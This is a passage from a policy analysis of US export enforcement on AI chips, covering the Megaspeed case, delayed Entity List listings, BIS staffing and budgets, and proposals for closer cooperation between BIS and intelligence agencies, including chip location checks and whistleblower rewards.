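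If officials did choose to delay listing Megaspeed, they may have done so as part of a wider policy of avoiding friction with Beijing, rather than to please Nvidia. Such a policy could also explain the eight-month gap in new listings and the reported decision to hold back DeepSeek's. However, listing a Singaporean data-centre company would presumably have angered Beijing less than listing DeepSeek.

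On the public evidence, a deliberate delay is the most likely explanation for most of 2026, and the criminal investigation probably accounts for some of the time before that. The reason for the delay is much less certain, because the public evidence doesn't show whether Lutnick made the decision himself, followed White House instructions or acted on a request that Justice hasn't disclosed.

On 4 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees invited Jensen Huang to a closed briefing to find out how far the Megaspeed affair had put national security at risk. House Democrats are seeking records from the administration, and CBS News has reported that Lutnick will testify about Nvidia on 17 December. He will presumably have to say whether and when anyone sent a proposal to list Megaspeed to the committee that decides on listings.

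If CBS's report is right, the investigators found a sensible way around the obstacle. BIS already has agents in FBI offices, and the FBI can more easily combine BIS's evidence with secret reporting. Taking a case to the FBI could preserve the chance of a prosecution, which might take years. But the FBI can't refuse an export licence or vote to put a company on the Entity List, so the decision to cut off the suspect's supplies would stay with Commerce and the other departments on the committee.

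## Why has a closer partnership been hard to build?

The investigators who reportedly took stalled chip cases to the FBI bypassed their superiors, but that doesn't give BIS a regular supply of intelligence. In July 2025, the White House asked for a closer partnership between BIS and the intelligence agencies. The obstacles range from a shortage of staff to a rule against commercial spying, and the evidence for them is very uneven. Auditors have counted BIS's positions year by year, but most of what the public knows about how much priority the intelligence agencies give export enforcement comes from Chung, a former officer who wants the agencies to do more.

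### Money and people

BIS needs people to read intelligence, check it and act on it. Its budget has grown a lot, though from a low base:

| Fiscal year | President's request | Amount Congress provided |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2013 | – | about $93 million |
| 2024 | – | about $190 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $414 million in a Senate committee's bill, which isn't law |

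The first two amounts follow from GAO's audit, which found a 52% increase after inflation. The 2026 request comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Torres' *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) gives the amount enacted for 2026 and the request for 2027. The Senate bill is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

Much of BIS's earlier growth did not add staff for chip controls. Of the 182 positions it gained between 2013 and 2024, 104 went to its newer supply-chain office and only one to Export Administration. Export Administration processed about 114 applications per position in 2013 and about 174 a decade later, though many of its staff do other work. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, at roughly the same rate as the number of end-use checks.

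BIS has also lacked Chinese language skills. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants Congress to give BIS more money and better software, wrote that the bureau had recently gone from one Mandarin speaker to two. BIS may have hired more since. An analyst who can't read Chinese will struggle to check an intelligence report against a Chinese company's own records.

BIS had 101 fewer employees in April 2026 than in 2024, a fall of 19%, according to government personnel data in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in Transport Topics. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025. The director in charge of semiconductor licensing had left, along with at least 15 licensing officers, and the office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff.

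These losses could hurt a partnership more than one would expect from the total. An NSA analyst who wants to know whether a suspicious order needs a licence has to find someone at BIS who understands both chips and the rules, and that person may have just left. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and hadn't wanted to change how they worked, but even if that is true, the bureau lost their experience.

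The departures explain less of the licensing slowdown than critics imply. In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. But the average was already 60 days in 2024, before most of the departures, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The administration's plan for 2027 would mainly add investigators. Kessler asked for 370 more positions in enforcement and 38 in Export Administration for engineers and technical experts to support enforcement. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), the Commerce Department wanted $152 million of the new money for 290 agents and 23 support specialists. More agents would help with the caseload, but BIS also needs analysts who can use intercepted messages in licence decisions,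 and the public figures don't show how many it would hire.

Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. BIS did impose about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, well above the $122 million that its enforcement unit received for 2026. But one settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Large fines come from established companies with money to pay them. A Malaysian shell company will probably have closed by the time BIS fines it, and refusing a licence because of an intelligence report brings in no money. If Congress judged the new agents by their fines, they would have a reason to neglect the cases where intelligence helps most.

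The increase overseas is easier to defend. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025. In fiscal 2025, officers stationed at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of its 1,840 end-use checks, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 officers all year. By July 2026, Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 and was asking for 65. An officer in Kuala Lumpur can visit a warehouse the day after an intelligence report mentions it, and may already know whom to call at Malaysian customs.

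BIS is almost certainly short of people, but nobody has shown how many it needs. GAO asked for the model behind BIS's staffing estimates and didn't get it. BIS made a five-year plan in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after a year. More staff wouldn't have fixed everything. By June 2025 BIS had inspected Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive, and it still took 17 months to list the company.

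BIS also does not always receive the money that Congress approves. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the budget office releasing only part of the emergency money that Congress had approved.

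### Promoting exports and restricting them

Commerce is supposed to help American companies sell abroad while also blocking some of those sales through BIS. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* treats BIS as part of both jobs, grouping it with agencies that together "help businesses get started, compete internationally, protect national security, and grow". The House Foreign Affairs Committee staff's study quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying that BIS had struggled to reconcile the two aims, especially over China.

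Suppose a Malaysian distributor buys $500 million of American servers a year, and intelligence analysts estimate that 10% of them end up in China. Putting the distributor on the Entity List may cost American manufacturers $450 million in lawful sales to stop $50 million in unlawful ones. Those manufacturers will complain to Commerce. Because Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings and publishes the results, its hesitation can delay a listing longer than hesitation at State or Energy.

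There is a good case for including someone in these decisions who considers costs like the $450 million. If a foreign company can supply the same goods, a listing costs American firms money without protecting anything. That argument is weaker for Nvidia's best chips, which have few substitutes, than for most of what BIS controls. But even with chips, honest customers in Malaysia may decide that American suppliers are unreliable. Intelligence agencies aren't set up to weigh such costs.

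Chung argues that intelligence can ease the conflict by making restrictions narrower. In the invented case, a second report might show that one subsidiary with one warehouse handles everything that goes to China. The committee could then list only that subsidiary, which Commerce would find much easier to accept. This won't work if the whole company is involved in the scheme, or if the owners can set up another subsidiary.

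House staff pointed to the Operating Committee's decisions on disputed licences as evidence of how often export promotion wins. In fiscal 2017 the departments failed to agree on 112 applications, and the chair went against the majority in 18 of them. In fiscal 2019 the chair did so in 23 of 179. The share fell from 16% to 13%, so the figures don't show that the chair was becoming more willing to overrule other departments. They also leave out cases in which a department gave way before the decision.

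More recent evidence fits the export-promotion theory poorly. BIS says it granted 16 new licences to companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, compared with over 2,100 under the Biden administration, a very large fall even after adjusting for the longer period. An agency focused on promoting exports would presumably also process licences for allies quickly, but American chip companies complained that licences for sales to countries such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025.

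Diplomacy seems a more likely reason for the delay in new listings. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report, cites people who said Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. One source said at least 75 Chinese companies in chipmaking and AI had gone through the committee. Another said that the previous year, officials had identified dozens of companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but hadn't listed them. BIS didn't directly answer questions about the delay, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

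Officials had some reason to fear retaliation. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to many companies owned by listed companies. Within days China announced broad limits on exports of rare earth magnets, which many American manufacturers need, and cited the BIS rule as one reason. The two presidents then agreed on a truce, and BIS suspended the rule for a year.

The suspension also made intelligence on hidden owners less useful. Under the rule, an analyst's proof that a listed company owned most of a Malaysian firm would have shown exporters that the firm was already off limits. While the rule is suspended, somebody has to propose listing the firm, win a vote and wait for Commerce to publish the listing.

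BIS ended the long gap in November 2026 by listing seven companies, but all seven are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, as Bot Mutiny notes. The listing is therefore weak evidence of whether the administration is now willing to list companies in China.

Moving BIS out of Commerce might reduce the pressure from exporters, but a president protecting a trade truce can give the same instructions to any department.

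### Who owns a case, and who gets the credit

The best evidence of rivalry concerns the departments that review licences. GAO documented two disputes between BIS and Defense. They disagreed about whose database should hold the official record, and Defense complained that BIS had removed licence conditions without asking. At cabinet level, Bessent and Lutnick quarrelled publicly over Megaspeed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) expressly named the Treasury and the National Security Council as the authors.

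There is much less evidence of rivalry between BIS and the spy agencies, though their incentives differ. BIS can show Congress figures such as the 65 criminal convictions, 705 detained shipments and 232 seizures in its latest annual report. Agencies often work on such cases together, and each may count the same conviction. One conviction on BIS's list was for conspiring to distribute heroin and fentanyl, in a case involving drones sent to Mexico to help smugglers.

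An intelligence agency that supplied the first tip in a chip case won't appear in the table, because naming it could expose the source. Its managers could still get credit in secret, for example if BIS told ODNI that it had used a particular report to stop a shipment of 64 servers. But BIS would have to keep track of which reports it had used, and nobody has shown publicly that it does.

A presidential order could settle some of these arguments by naming one agency to lead each chip case. The existing order on export enforcement, from 2010, gives no agency primary authority. That arrangement is untidy, but if CBS News is right about what happened at Commerce in 2025, investigators could go to the FBI partly because Commerce didn't have sole control of the cases. If BIS had been the sole lead, a decision by its leaders to stop would have been much harder to get around.

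### Competing for collectors' time

The intelligence agencies decide what to collect largely through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a classified ranking that matches subjects, such as weapons proliferation, with the countries and groups that matter for each. The president approves the main priorities, and the Director of National Intelligence manages the framework. Agencies use it when they divide up money, satellites, linguists and analysts.

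A small difference in rank can decide how much help BIS gets. Suppose an NSA team has 400 hours of Chinese-language translation available each week. Military commanders ask for 250 hours on forces near Taiwan, cyber defenders ask for 120 hours on hackers, and BIS asks for 100 hours on chip brokers. If BIS ranks last, it gets 30 hours. If it ranks second, it gets all 100, but the cyber defenders lose 70 of theirs. Someone would have to argue that those 70 hours were better spent on chip brokers than on hackers.

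BIS is badly placed to win that argument. Unlike the armed forces, it has no intelligence agency of its own. The armed forces can also point to lives at risk, while the harm from a missed shipment of servers may not appear for years, if at all. Chung says that without sustained support from the White House and Congress, intelligence agencies will treat export enforcement as a secondary task. He adds that technical experts are scarce even inside the NSA, where the AI Security Center has to compete for them.

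The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the ranking is secret. Chip smuggling may already rank higher than he suggests. The NSA put its name to the September 2026 advisory on distillation, which involved extensive work on Chinese AI companies. American officials also reached a conclusion about Alice Huang's alleged ties to Chinese intelligence. However, helping BIS enforce a licence requirement was not the main purpose in either case.

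The agencies may also have useful information that they collected for other purposes. Messages that the NSA collects to follow China's military research could easily mention where a laboratory bought its chips. BIS would then need somebody to notice this and report it, which takes far less effort than a new collection programme. A higher priority would help here too, because analysts choose what to report partly by what their customers have asked for.

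The president could make export-control evasion a higher intelligence priority without a new law, and Congress could support that with money and reporting requirements in its annual intelligence bill. Neither step would give BIS the clearances and secure rooms it needs to receive the resulting intelligence.

### What companies fear

Companies give BIS information that they would never show a competitor, including their customers' names, their prices and the designs of unreleased chips. They have to file licence applications, but their tips and admissions are voluntary, and Chung fears they would hold these back if the bureau worked closely with spy agencies.

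He proposes to keep companies' reports on their own compliance away from the people who decide what intelligence agencies should collect. BIS staff who talk to industry would work separately from those who work with the agencies. Inspectors general or independent reviewers would check for misuse of company data. Officials would say clearly that the agencies' job is to watch foreign smugglers rather than American businesses.

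A complete separation would lose some of the benefits of a partnership. Suppose an American manufacturer tells BIS that a Malaysian reseller keeps asking to have servers delivered to an empty office. The report contains the reseller's email address, the price it offered, and the names of three other customers who complained about the reseller. The email address could be very useful to the NSA, which doesn't need the price or the other customers' names.

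A better firewall would therefore block only certain kinds of information. BIS could pass on details that identify the foreign buyer, remove the rest, and keep a record of each transfer for the inspector general. It could also promise not to pass on a company's admission of its own mistakes unless a crime or an urgent threat was involved. These limits would not stop the NSA from sending intelligence to BIS.

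Companies may be losing some trust in Commerce for reasons unrelated to the intelligence agencies. Powers notes that Commerce is already engaging less with industry. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that when companies complained about delays, Kessler said to call him to get a licence approved. A company that depends on one senior official's goodwill may hesitate to report an embarrassing problem to him.

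A firewall could begin with an internal order at Commerce. Companies would probably trust it more if Congress wrote it into law, because the next Commerce Secretary could cancel an order.

### The ban on commercial spying

American intelligence agencies are not supposed to steal foreign companies' secrets to help American companies compete. Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, applies this rule to signals intelligence, the kind the NSA collects. The agencies may collect foreign commercial information or trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners.

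That leaves plenty of room for work on smuggling. If the NSA reads a broker's messages to find out whether 64 servers are going to Shenzhen, it is trying to enforce a national security control, and it may need to read prices and contracts to do so. An earlier presidential directive, from 2014, explicitly excluded identifying trade or sanctions violations from what counted as seeking a competitive advantage. The NSA would plainly be forbidden, however, from copying Huawei's chip designs and giving them to Nvidia.

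The harder cases are in between. To help BIS write a rule, an agency might collect secret production figures from a factory that makes Huawei's chips. The purpose is legitimate, but Nvidia would want to see the figures, and the resulting decision could be worth billions of dollars to it. BIS might also warn one American server manufacturer that a customer is a front for a Chinese company. That manufacturer would avoid a violation, while a competitor that didn't get the warning would lose its servers and might be fined. BIS could reduce the problem by warning every likely supplier at once.

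Intelligence officials' caution is easier to understand because Commerce both restricts and promotes exports. It asks for Huawei's production figures to help restrict exports, but it also wants Nvidia to sell more chips, so an NSA lawyer may reasonably ask which part of the department will read the figures. Chung says legal grey areas like this make the agencies slow to commit people to export enforcement, though he doesn't describe a case in which the ban stopped a particular project. He also thinks the problem is manageable, since the agencies have helped to stop weapons proliferation for years under similar limits.

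Written legal guidance would probably be enough. It could say that agencies may collect intelligence on foreign procurement networks, hidden owners and the use of controlled chips. It could also require BIS to keep foreign companies' technical secrets away from Commerce's trade-promotion staff and from American companies.

### What a budget, an order or a law could change

| Obstacle, best supported first | Quality of the evidence | Most useful remedy |
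|---|---|---|
| Too few experienced staff at BIS | Strong on the numbers, weaker on how many BIS needs | Budget |
| Delayed listings at Commerce | Strong that they happened, weaker on why | Order from the president, or a legal deadline |
| Rivalry between agencies | Good for licensing departments, thin for spy agencies | Order on who leads and who must share |
| Low priority for collection | One informed source; the ranking is secret | Order from the president |
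| Companies' distrust | Plausible, but no documented case | Law that protects their data |
| Ban on commercial spying | The rule leaves room; one source describes caution | Written legal guidance |

A presidential order would be the quickest way to remove most of these obstacles. The November 2026 rule on remote access shows how much an order can do. BIS promised in early 2025 to replace the Biden administration's chip rule but still hadn't by the following June. Then the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a rule and had BIS issue it. But orders can also cause delay. If Reuters' sources are right, the listings stalled because the administration wanted to avoid trouble with China, so the president, who is best placed to release them, may want them held back.

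More funding would take years to help, because a new agent or analyst needs a clearance and then some years of experience. Congress could give BIS steadier funding by letting it charge a modest fee for some licence applications, as House Foreign Affairs Committee staff recommended and the Foundation for American Innovation repeated. Fee income would rise with the workload, but BIS would depend on the companies it regulates and would lose income if applications fell sharply, as they did in 2025.

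A law takes the longest but is the hardest to reverse. One bill, H.R. 4920, would replace BIS's main computer systems and expand its data-sharing with other agencies, including intelligence agencies, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Congress could also address the delayed listings directly by requiring Commerce to publish each listing within, say, 30 days of the committee's approval, unless the president signs a waiver and sends it to Congress in secret. A president could still hold back a listing to protect a trade truce, but lawmakers would no longer have to ask whether Commerce, Justice or the White House had done it.

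## What forms of closer partnership have been proposed, and would they work?

The White House first asked for this partnership in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. The plan recommended that Commerce lead a new effort to "collaborate with IC [intelligence community] officials on global chip export control enforcement." The officials would look for countries through which smugglers were sending chips. BIS could then carry out more checks in those countries, especially where it had no export control officer.

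The recommendation covers where to inspect, but not how intelligence should reach a licensing officer or the committee that controls the Entity List, and it has no deadline or budget. A separate recommendation, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), would send intelligence on foreign AI projects to several bodies, including CAISI, the Energy Department and the National Security Council, but not to BIS. A report on a Chinese laboratory could therefore reach Commerce's model testers without reaching the bureau that controls the laboratory's access to chips. Vivek Chilukuri, a CNAS researcher, commented that intelligence agencies usually look abroad and Commerce looks at home, and that the government rarely combines the two.

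It is unclear whether Commerce ever set up the effort as a distinct programme, and any arrangement with the intelligence agencies might be secret. Two months after the plan came out, Chung complained that it lacked details on implementation. Some of what the plan called for has happened since. BIS has put more enforcement officials abroad, and the November 2026 rule focuses on five countries with a high risk of diversion. But neither step shows that BIS now works more closely with the intelligence agencies.

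Most of the more detailed designs come from researchers, former officials and members of Congress:

| Proposal | What it would change | Legal step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed analysts at BIS | They could search secret files for the buyers in pending sales | Agreements between agencies | About ten salaries |
| A joint cell at the coordination center | Several agencies would work from the same leads | Agreements, or a new presidential order | Staff from each agency |
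| An intelligence office in Commerce | Commerce would have its own analysts and a seat in the intelligence community | A joint designation by two officials, or a law | Permanent staff and secure rooms |
| Better data systems and more analysts | BIS could find links in records it already holds | Money from Congress | $44.6 million a year, by CSIS's estimate |
| Declassified warnings | Exporters and allies would know what to look for | Usually none | Mostly analysts' time |
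| Location checks, export reports and rewards | BIS would depend less on secret sources | A rule or a law | Mostly paid by companies |

### Ten borrowed analysts

Chung's first proposal is the cheapest. About ten people from the CIA, the NSA, the NGA and Treasury's intelligence office would work with BIS's enforcement staff as detailees. They would come from teams that already study computing power and smuggling. Chung says that agency heads could arrange this through written agreements, without a new law or budget. (Agencies generally can't lend staff for free unless the work also serves their own mission, but keeping chips from the Chinese military should pass that test.)

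A detailee could match reports to sales. When the server manufacturer applied for a licence to supply the Malaysian trading company, an NSA detailee could search the agency's files for the buyer that day, so nobody would need to remember an email from March. She could also tell her NSA colleagues whether BIS had used their report.

Ten detailees couldn't research the foreign buyer in every sale. If each buyer took two days and each detailee worked 220 days a year, they could research 1,100 buyers a year. That is a small fraction of the applications BIS receives, so they would have to limit their work to AI chips and a few risky countries. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million a year, or about 1% of BIS's 2026 budget.

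Finding the detailees somewhere to work is harder. Chung suggests that ODNI lend the group secure rooms and classified computers until Congress pays for permanent ones at BIS. That would let the work start quickly, but ODNI's headquarters is in Virginia, so the detailees could end up miles from the licensing officers they were supposed to help. Waiting for a small secure room in the Commerce building would probably be better.

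The lending agencies could also take their people back. Staff borrowed by ODNI had apparently returned to their home agencies by June 2026, and in a crisis over Taiwan the NSA would want its Chinese linguists back at once. Two-year terms would make the agreement more stable, though an agency head could still break it. The risk of recall matters less if the project is a trial. After a year, BIS could count the sales that the detailees' searches had stopped or cleared, and end the project if there were very few.

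In the Megaspeed case, detailees could have passed any early doubts about Alice Huang to BIS's agents, but they couldn't have added the company to the Entity List.

### A joint cell outside Commerce

Chung would also set up a permanent cell for AI chips in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center. The cell would have teams to choose which smugglers to pursue, a unit to vet buyers, and a group to collect and analyse information with help from CAISI and companies. The center's founding order already gives it an intelligence liaison and a role in sharing information, so much of this could start without a new law. The president could amend the order to require agencies to send staff.

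A shared cell would let more people see each case than placing detailees inside BIS would. If BIS's leaders stop an investigation, perhaps nobody outside the bureau will know it existed. In a shared cell, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations would have the same lead and could keep pursuing it. According to CBS News, frustrated BIS investigators were already taking cases to the FBI. A cell would make such referrals routine, and agents wouldn't have to go around their superiors.

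But investigators run the center, and they may treat a good lead mainly as the start of a prosecution. A licensing officer needs to know about a suspicious buyer within weeks, while an agent may want to keep that information secret for a year. Putting a licensing officer in the cell won't help if the agents can stop her from using what she learns.

One solution would be to send every report on a buyer to BIS's licensing staff by default. An investigator who wanted BIS to wait would have to ask a senior official in writing and give an end date. In the Megaspeed case, that written request would have shown whether the Justice Department asked Commerce to hold off on a listing, and for how long. Members of Congress are still trying to reconstruct Commerce's decisions. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) reported that two House Democrats gave Lutnick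 until 1 December to provide records and written answers about Nvidia's contacts with officials.

The cell would also have given Singapore's police one office to ask about Super Micro, although prosecutors might still have refused.

The center has had a broad mandate since 2010 but, by Chung's account, has mostly just kept agencies from interfering with each other's work. Another order without analysts to carry it out would probably have the same result.

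### An intelligence office for Commerce

Commerce could instead have its own intelligence office, as the Treasury does. Congress created Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2004. In 2004 it became part of a new Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, which put it under the same senior official as the staff who administer financial sanctions.

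Chung cites Treasury's changes after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a model for BIS, because Treasury began to pursue terrorists' financial networks rather than react to individual cases. Treasury gained intelligence funding, a say in the intelligence community's priorities, and analysts with access to secret reporting. An analyst who identified a terrorist group's financier could take the evidence to sanctions officials in the same organisation, who could freeze the financier's assets in the United States.

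Commerce might not need a new law to join the intelligence community. Under the National Security Act, the president can designate an office in any department as a member. The Director of National Intelligence and the department's head can also do so jointly. The Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office joined this way in 2006, while the rest of the agency stayed outside. Commerce could likewise have a small office join without BIS's licensing staff, though Congress would still have to fund the office.

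A permanent office would improve BIS's limited ability to direct intelligence collection more than detailees would. It could tell collectors what BIS needs, argue for that work over competing requests, and keep its staff during a crisis.

However, Treasury had advantages that Commerce would lack. Banks keep records of payments and report suspicious ones to Treasury. Many international dollar payments pass through American banks, but a server can change hands several times in Malaysia without any American company knowing. Treasury can also threaten to cut off a foreign bank's access to dollars, which could destroy its business. By contrast, a shell company that BIS puts on the Entity List loses future deliveries but keeps the chips it already has.

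The politics also differ, because Commerce promotes exports and BIS has licensed chip sales to China, while no one in Washington wanted Americans to do more business with al-Qaeda. A Commerce analyst estimating Huawei's output might know which answer her superiors preferred. ODNI's standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, and analysts elsewhere could challenge a biased estimate, but only if Commerce shared it with them.

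Companies would also want a firewall around their trade secrets before the office opened.

The Megaspeed case is a poor argument for this proposal. If Bessent is right, Treasury, State and the Pentagon had all wanted for months to list the company. All three have intelligence offices, and that wasn't enough to get it listed.

### Better computers, and people to use them

CSIS put the most precise price on reform, shortly after the United States introduced the first chip controls in October 2022. It recommended that Congress give BIS another $44.6 million a year:

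- $25 million for data systems and the staff to run them, for five years
- $18.4 million for 48 more positions in Export Enforcement
- $1.2 million for classified office space.

The new systems would connect records automatically. CSIS gave the example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that shares a phone number with a company supplying engines to the Russian military. An analyst using web searches and spreadsheets could easily miss the match, but a database that linked every company by phone number, address and director would find it at once.

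CSIS thought such tools could make analysts five to ten times more productive. It based the price on similar projects at other agencies, but didn't test the productivity claim on BIS's own work. The claim is plausible for simple searches, given how much time BIS's staff reportedly spent looking for data, but less so for deciding whether a buyer is honest. Software can now also translate Chinese company records cheaply, which would help because BIS recently had only two Mandarin speakers.

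BIS has since received about as much extra money as CSIS wanted. Its annual funding rose by about $45 million between fiscal 2024 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation. But it may not have spent the money on the systems, and its 2027 request is mainly for agents. H.R. 4920, the bill to replace BIS's main computer systems, hasn't become law.

CSIS recognised that making analysts faster might only leave more companies waiting to be investigated. Analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than BIS could investigate. Suppose they find 400 a year and officials can visit 300. If new software helps analysts find 2,000 and BIS hires nobody else, 1,700 will go unvisited instead of 100.

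That could still be an improvement. The 300 most suspicious companies out of 2,000 should include more smugglers than 300 out of a list of 400, as long as the software ranks them reasonably well. BIS could test this by sending some inspectors to companies chosen at random and comparing the results.

Better systems would also make secret intelligence more useful. If the NSA supplied a broker's phone number, BIS could check it against every application and shipment on file. A search like this might have connected Shao's companies to Megaspeed, if they shared an address, a phone number or a bank account.

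### Warnings that exporters and allies can read

An exporter can't act on a secret report, so Chung wants the agencies to remove the sensitive parts and publish more of what they know. A warning might describe the names shell companies tend to use, the places smugglers send goods through, or how smugglers place orders. Chung points to early 2022, when the United States published intelligence about Russia's military buildup around Ukraine. That helped rally allies and gave Ukraine more time to prepare.

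Smugglers would also read any public warnings. If the agencies announced that front companies often had "Cloud Technology" in their names, brokers would quickly choose different names. The agencies would do better to publish signs that are hard to fake, such as a data centre's electricity supply, since a sham data centre can't easily get another three megawatts. They could save the clues that are easier to fake for private warnings to the suppliers most likely to receive an order.

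A private warning might have been the most useful measure in the Megaspeed case. BIS could have warned the main server manufacturers long before the listing, without publicly accusing Megaspeed. But if the charges against Super Micro's co-founder are true, which he denies, a warning to the company's leaders could have reached one of the smugglers. BIS would have to choose recipients carefully, perhaps warning a company's compliance staff instead of its executives.

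Chung also suggests having intelligence analysts continually look for companies to add to the Unverified List, which would give exporters a public warning without the near-ban that comes with the Entity List. He says the Unverified List now relies too much on exporters collecting signed statements from buyers, which smugglers can easily falsify. Commerce might have accepted adding Megaspeed to the Unverified List in 2025 more readily than adding it to the Entity List, but only if BIS couldn't confirm that the company's business was legitimate. The results of the inspection are still secret.

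Chung proposes a standing arrangement to share intelligence on AI with allies such as the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. He argues that some governments will help more readily through quiet intelligence channels than in public, where they might face pressure from China. He compares the arrangement to the committee through which Western countries coordinated limits on sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

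Those four countries make chips or the machines that produce them. Sharing intelligence with them could help stop a Taiwanese factory from making Huawei's chips for a front company. It would do much less to stop smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, which Chung doesn't include. Both trade heavily with China, and neither sees it the way Western Europe saw the Soviet Union.

An agreement with Malaysia could be much smaller. BIS might send customs officers the serial numbers of suspicious servers, and the officers could report what they found without learning where BIS got the tip. This would help them act on a warning from Washington before the servers are flown out of Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia would need an incentive, and Emily Kilcrease of CNAS suggests faster licences for countries that cooperate.

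Commerce has relied more on threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion might face penalties, such as a lower status in the export-control system. This threat might persuade Malaysia to inspect more shipments, but it could also discourage officials from reporting smuggling, because each case would count as evidence against their own country. Commerce could make reporting less risky by promising not to penalise a government for cases it reported itself.

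A modest first step could be for the United States and Singapore to regularly exchange the names of companies they suspect. Had they done so, they could have discovered much earlier that their investigations of Megaspeed overlapped.

### Asking the chip where it is

If a chip could prove its own location, BIS would need fewer secret sources to find smuggled servers. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring this kind of location verification, alongside the partnership with intelligence agencies.

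One method uses a chip's reply time to check how far away it is. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret digital key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, could pass this test, but a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would fail because its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

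A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a slow reply proves very little. The chip might be in China, or in Malaysia on a bad connection. A chip that doesn't reply could be broken, still in its box, or in a secure data centre without an internet connection. After allowing some time for installation, BIS would have to treat silence as a reason to ask questions and perhaps visit.

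The location check would have suited parts of the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. A dummy server would have failed it because it has no working chip to sign a response. If the chips reportedly missing from Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites had been able to respond to the check, Nvidia might have had a list, by serial number, of those that did not. Some of these could have been in unopened boxes, but inspectors would have known from the list which boxes to open.

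Location checks can't show who is using a chip. They would not have caught the Chinese engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives, because the chips the engineers wanted to use were in Malaysia.

Foreign customers may also dislike the idea. *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports an objection that the White House's proposal could push America's trading partners towards chips from other countries. The concern is reasonable, since China summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20 after American lawmakers proposed tracking features. But a timing check needs only an occasional signed answer, not access to the customer's data or the power to switch the chip off. Nvidia's best chips also have few substitutes. A public design that outside engineers could inspect would help persuade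 customers in countries such as Malaysia, though probably not the Chinese government.

Companies may act first. Nvidia has already developed software that lets data-centre owners see where their chips are, but it is optional, so smugglers can avoid detection by not installing it. On 30 November 2026, days before Jensen Huang testified to Congress, the company announced wider export-control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

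### Export reports and rewards

BIS can also ask exporters and data centres for more information. The November rule, for example, requires reports on licence-free sales to American companies in the five countries.

Honest companies' reports could expose a dishonest reseller even though he won't file any himself. Suppose a distributor reports selling him 500 servers. If he later tells BIS that he has 200 and has sold none, BIS can ask about the other 300. The reports would be most useful if they included serial numbers, because BIS could then combine the reports with location checks and recognise a server that turned up somewhere else. The added paperwork would fall mainly on companies that already follow the rules, but BIS could limit it by requiring details only for large shipments.

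Rewards might persuade insiders to share information that would not appear on any form. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would have BIS pay people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar programme and pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, someone whose tip led to BIS's $95 million settlement with Cadence could have received between $9.5 million and $28.5 million.

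A warehouse worker in Malaysia might get nothing under the same formula, because the shell company that owned the servers would have no money to pay a fine. BIS could instead offer a share of the value of any chips that officials seize. Malaysian customs stopped servers worth about $13 million in June 2026, and a 10% share would be $1.3 million. But Malaysia held the servers, so Congress would probably have to provide the money.

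Large rewards would also attract poor tips, and BIS's agents already have too many cases. The bureau could reject anonymous claims without documents, but this might deter frightened employees who know something important.

Someone at Megaspeed or one of its suppliers might have come forward sooner for a reward of a few million dollars. But if CBS News is right that cases went no further than Commerce, another tip to BIS could have gone no further either. A rewards programme should send a copy of each serious tip to an office outside BIS, such as the FBI or Commerce's inspector general.

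### What Congress is considering

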